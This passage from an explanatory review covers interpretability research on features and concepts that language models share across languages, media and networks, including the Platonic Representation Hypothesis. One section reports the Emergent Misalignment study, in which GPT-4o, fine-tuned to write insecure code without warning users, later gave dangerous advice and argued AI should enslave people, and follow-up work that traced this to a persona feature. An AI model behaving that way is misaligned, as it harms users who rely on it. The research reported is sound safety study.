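| Opposite | Synonym, taken from an English prompt | A synonym of "small", in the language of the prompt |
| Small | Hot, taken from an English prompt | The opposite of "hot", in the language of the prompt |
| Language of the prompt | Another language | The opposite of "small", in the new language |

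The relation, the word and the language can therefore each be replaced separately. The synonym features had to be about four times as active as in an ordinary synonym prompt to change the answer, so the researchers have probably found only part of the mechanism. This threshold was similar in all three languages, as expected if the mechanism is shared.

To test more than these prompts, the researchers compared paragraphs with their translations. They divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. If 60 features are active in English, 60 in French and 40 in both, the overlap is 40/80 = 0.5 (invented numbers). Compared with unrelated paragraphs, translations shared many features in the middle layers and few in the first and last ones. The overlap was higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different alphabets.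 *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) also reports that languages share representations in the middle layers, and that changing a few features can replace one output language with another.

But models do not treat all languages equally. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the shared features for "large" often act more directly on the English word than on its translations. *Bridging the Language Gap*, by Sun, Huang and colleagues, describes models that correctly answer a question requiring several facts when it is asked in English but get it wrong in another language. The models may lack the facts in that language, or they may have the facts but be unable to retrieve them when using it.

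Claude 3.5 Haiku also reuses an arithmetic feature in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. The feature is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Lindsey and colleagues also found it active in a table of astronomical observations and in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998. This is better evidence of an abstract variable than the translations, because a citation contains no word for addition. However, the training text contains huge numbers of citations, so the model did not have to transfer addition to an unfamiliar domain.

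### Eyes in prose, punctuation and code

A language model can also process representations of the same object in different text-based media. Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, compared prose with ASCII art, which makes pictures from punctuation marks, and SVG, a code that draws with instructions such as "circle at these coordinates". In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one feature was active on descriptions of eyes in several languages, on the @ signs used as eyes in an ASCII face, and on the SVG circles that drew eyes. The researchers had removed all comments that could identify the parts.

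The eye feature responded to an @ sign only when the top of a head appeared above it, and to an SVG circle only when an earlier circle represented the face. A concept of "eye" requires this sensitivity to context, but the features were also sensitive to the order of the code. In a hand-drawn picture of a dog, no nose feature responded until the researchers moved the nose's line of code below the lines for the eyes, which presumably did not change how the picture looked. When they moved a dog's mouth away from its eyes in the code, the mouth feature responded most to the dog's red collar.

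They also steered a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, while it drew a copy of a smiling SVG face. They picked each feature by its response to ordinary sentences. Pushing against the feature for "smile" produced a frown, and a weaker push produced a straight mouth. Steering with the same feature also turned an ASCII smile into a frown. Steering with a feature for "cat" added ears and whiskers. A random push would be unlikely to produce such specific changes, but Tarng and colleagues describe no such control and call their results preliminary. Features that promote a word in the output steered better than features that recognise it in the input, so recognising a smile and drawing one may rely on partly different features.

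The model received all three media as text, and its training data probably included many drawings with comments such as "left eye". It may have learned the connection from those labels rather than from the shapes.

### A vector for a relation

If a model represents the relation "opposite" separately from the words it connects, researchers should be able to extract that relation from one prompt and insert it into another. They do this with a *function vector*. They first give the model examples such as "hot → cold, big → small" and record the outputs of its attention heads, the units that make up its attention layers. Then they give it examples that pair unrelated words, and restore the recorded output of one head at a time. The function vector is the sum of the outputs of the heads that do most to bring back the right answer.

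In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for seven relations from four open language models, using three formats: English word pairs, word pairs in another language, and English multiple-choice questions. Two vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from word pairs and the other from multiple-choice questions.

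The researchers then used a different method, selecting heads whose outputs were similar for the same relation whatever the format. They called the sum of these outputs a *concept vector*. In each of the four models, the two methods' top five heads did not overlap.

To compare the vectors, they mixed examples of opposites with examples of translation into French, and steered the model towards opposites. In one case from Llama 3.1 70B, the last word was "salty". Without steering, the model gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. The table shows which output gained the most probability, in percentage points.

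| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| French word pairs | start of a French word for "sweet", +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector carried the format along with the relation. Across all the relations, concept vectors had more consistent effects than function vectors, but usually smaller ones. They also did much worse when the prompt gave no examples. In an earlier test in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), Llama 3.1 70B answered 58% of such prompts correctly with function vectors and 2% with concept vectors. Concept vectors, the more abstract of the two, can strengthen a relation that the prompt already contains but can hardly introduce one. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that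 concept vectors may detect a relation while function vectors apply it, or that concept vectors belong to a backup mechanism.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, inserting features from an English prompt changed the relation in French and Chinese without changing the language. The difference may come from the method. Lindsey and colleagues separated features for the relation from features for the language, whereas a function vector adds up the outputs of whole attention heads, which carry both. Their study also used only one kind of sentence and did not test multiple choice.

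*Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) extracted relation vectors for spatial relations in images, using models that accept both images and text. Combining the vectors for simple relations helped with analogies about diagonal relations, such as "above-left", for which nobody had extracted a vector. This is some evidence that vectors for simple relations can be combined to represent new ones, but the method needs worked examples to choose which vectors to combine.

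### "Next" in an unfamiliar alphabet

Opiełka and colleagues found no stable vector for "next" or "previous" in their 2025 experiments. They scored each attention head by how closely the similarity between its outputs matched whether the prompts shared a concept. The best head scored 0.75 for relations such as "opposite" but only 0.16 for "next" and "previous". Llama 3.1 70B still correctly answered 98% of questions about familiar lists, such as the day after Monday. It may have stored each list separately or represented "next" in a form that these linear methods miss.

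Puzzles with letters help to distinguish a memorised list from a general concept. If "abc" becomes "abd", then "pqr" should become "pqs". A solver that has the concept of "next" can do the same in a shuffled alphabet, as long as the puzzle shows the new order. Llama's accuracy fell as the alphabet became less familiar:

| Alphabet | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35% | 4% |
| 2 letters out of order | 10% | 4% |
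| 5 letters out of order | 5% | 4% |
| 10 or 20 letters out of order | 0% | 4% |
| Symbols instead of letters | 15% | 10% |

The lower scores represent three or fewer correct answers out of about 20 puzzles per alphabet, but they are clearly below the score on the ordinary alphabet.

Lewis and Mitchell had found a similar decline in GPT-4 in 2024, while people's scores stayed high. They also tested analogies between short stories, where GPT-4's choice depended on the order of the answers and paraphrasing seemed to affect it more than it affected people. Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that shuffled alphabets also test counting, because the solver has to locate letters in an unfamiliar list. When they let GPT-4 write and run code for that step, it solved such puzzles about as well as people did. The failures may therefore reflect difficulty with keeping track of positions more than difficulty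 with analogy. All these models date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones may do better.

### An unintended far transfer

Betley, Tan and colleagues showed in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that narrow training can change a language model's behaviour in subjects that the training data never mention. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code without warning the user. Afterwards the model sometimes gave dangerous advice or argued that AI should enslave people. About 20% of its answers to selected questions unrelated to code were of this kind, compared with almost none before. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the users in the examples explained that they wanted insecure code for a class on security, so what transferred must have depended on the apparent intention behind the code.

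In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the model, using a sparse autoencoder to find features that fine-tuning had made more active. One of these features responds to morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Steering an unmodified model towards this feature made it give harmful answers, and steering a fine-tuned model away from it improved the model's behaviour. Also in 2025, Soligo, Turner and colleagues used a single direction from one fine-tuned model to remove most of the bad behaviour from versions fine-tuned on other data.

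The model seems to have linked code to advice through a variable for the kind of person who is speaking. This link probably existed before fine-tuning, since pretraining text is full of characters who behave badly in more than one way. Fine-tuning changed the value of this shared variable.

### Neighbours in two networks

These results all concern variables shared within one network. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) went further in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposing that the representations of different networks converge as the networks become more capable, even when one learns only from images and another only from text. They reason that images and text both come from the same world, so good models of either should resemble a model of that world.

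Huh and colleagues measured convergence by comparing neighbours. They took pictures with captions, ran the pictures through an image network and the captions through a language model, and found the *k* most similar items to each one in both networks. The score is the average share of these neighbours that the networks have in common:

score = average over all items of (number of shared neighbours / *k*)

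Take four captioned photographs and *k* = 1. Suppose the image network groups them mainly by background and the language model mainly by animal:

| Photograph | Nearest for the image network | Nearest for the language model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | Horse on grass | Dog on sofa | 0 |
| Dog on sofa | Cat on sofa | Dog on grass | 0 |
| Horse on grass | Dog on grass | Dog on grass | 1 |
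| Cat on sofa | Dog on sofa | Dog on sofa | 1 |

The score is 2/4 = 0.5. Two unrelated networks would score *k*/(*n* − 1) = 1/3 on average, where *n* is the number of items.

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and *k* = 10, and found that better language models agreed more with image networks. The agreement was modest in absolute terms. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 for one typical pair under these conditions, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten on average, though chance would give about 0.01.

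### Wider, deeper and larger

Other similarity measures compare the whole arrangement of the items instead of just each item's nearest neighbours. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that network size inflates these scores. If each item has more activations than there are items in the test, even unrelated representations look similar. Deeper networks also get higher scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match.

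To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and computed the best match again, many times over. The threshold τ is a score that shuffled captions rarely exceed, and the corrected score is

(score − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if the score is below τ.

In an invented example, a score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.30 give a corrected score of 0.10/0.70 ≈ 0.14. After the correction, the correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one common global measure but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks increasingly agree on which items are close to each other but not on how far apart they are.

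Koepke and colleagues object that even this agreement is coarse. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1%, and in such a small collection two networks may match the same items because there are no closer ones. In the example above, both networks match the horse on grass with the dog on grass. If someone adds a cow on grass and a horse on sand, the image network will match the original horse with the cow, and the language model will match it with the other horse, so the two will no longer agree.

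The score between pictures and text also fell, from 0.135 to 0.008, when Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items. Scores for pairs of networks trained on the same medium stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. When *k* grew with the collection to always cover the nearest 1% of items, the score between pictures and text stayed stable. So picture and text networks share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Short captions explain only part of the gap, because longer captions stopped raising the score at about 100 to 250 words.

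The link between a language model's ability and its agreement with image networks has also weakened. Among recent language models, agreement no longer rises with scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge, though the trend partly continues on older tests that are closer to predicting the next word. Koepke and colleagues kept the image networks fixed, so better image networks might restore some of the trend.

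Whether networks also share global structure is still disputed. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, linked all the items in each network by the shortest possible set of connections and counted the connections that two networks shared. This overlap generally grew with ability, even after correction, but shrank when they also required the distances to match. They take the overlap as evidence that agreement extends beyond local neighbourhoods. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the shortest set always links each item to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88% of the shared connections in the pairs of networks it examined, so the new measure mostly repeats the old comparison of local neighbourhoods.

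Scientific models offer a comparison without captions. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly sixty models of molecules, materials and proteins. The models took different inputs, such as strings of symbols or the positions of atoms, but their representations were often similar. On structures similar to the training data, models that predict the forces between atoms had more similar representations the more accurate they were. On very different structures, nearly all the models produced similar representations that contained little information, so high similarity can also be a sign that networks have failed in the same way.

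### From similar geometry to a usable concept

A neighbour score combines all the differences between items, so it can't show whether two networks share a particular variable. Two networks that arrange fluid simulations mainly by brightness and speed could agree on most neighbours even if only one of them represented rotation, because rotation might contribute little to the distances. Two networks could also both represent rotation accurately but disagree on most neighbours because they weight other variables differently. Koepke and colleagues cite work in which networks behaved alike although their representations did not match.

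Two networks can share neighbours without using the same directions for concepts. Rotating all of a network's activations leaves every distance and the neighbour score unchanged, but a concept direction from the original network no longer points the right way. Transferring it requires a map from one activation space to the other, and such maps sometimes exist. According to Koepke and colleagues, Merullo and colleagues showed in 2023 that a simple linear map could connect an image network to a language model while both stayed frozen. The map was trained, so the result is partly due to the data used to fit it.

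A fairer test would fit the map on examples unrelated to the concept. For two physics networks, an experimenter could fit it on simulations without vortices, use it to translate the vortex direction from the first network, and steer the second network with the result. If this produced vortices and random directions sent through the same map did not, the networks would represent rotation similarly enough for a direction from one to work in the other.

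This test and the neighbour score both need paired data, such as a picture and its caption or two representations of the same simulation. There are no such pairs for a network trained on share prices and one trained on fluid flows, because no price history corresponds to a particular velocity field. An experimenter could pair calm markets with smooth flows and volatile markets with turbulent ones, but the analogy would then come from the experimenter rather than the networks.
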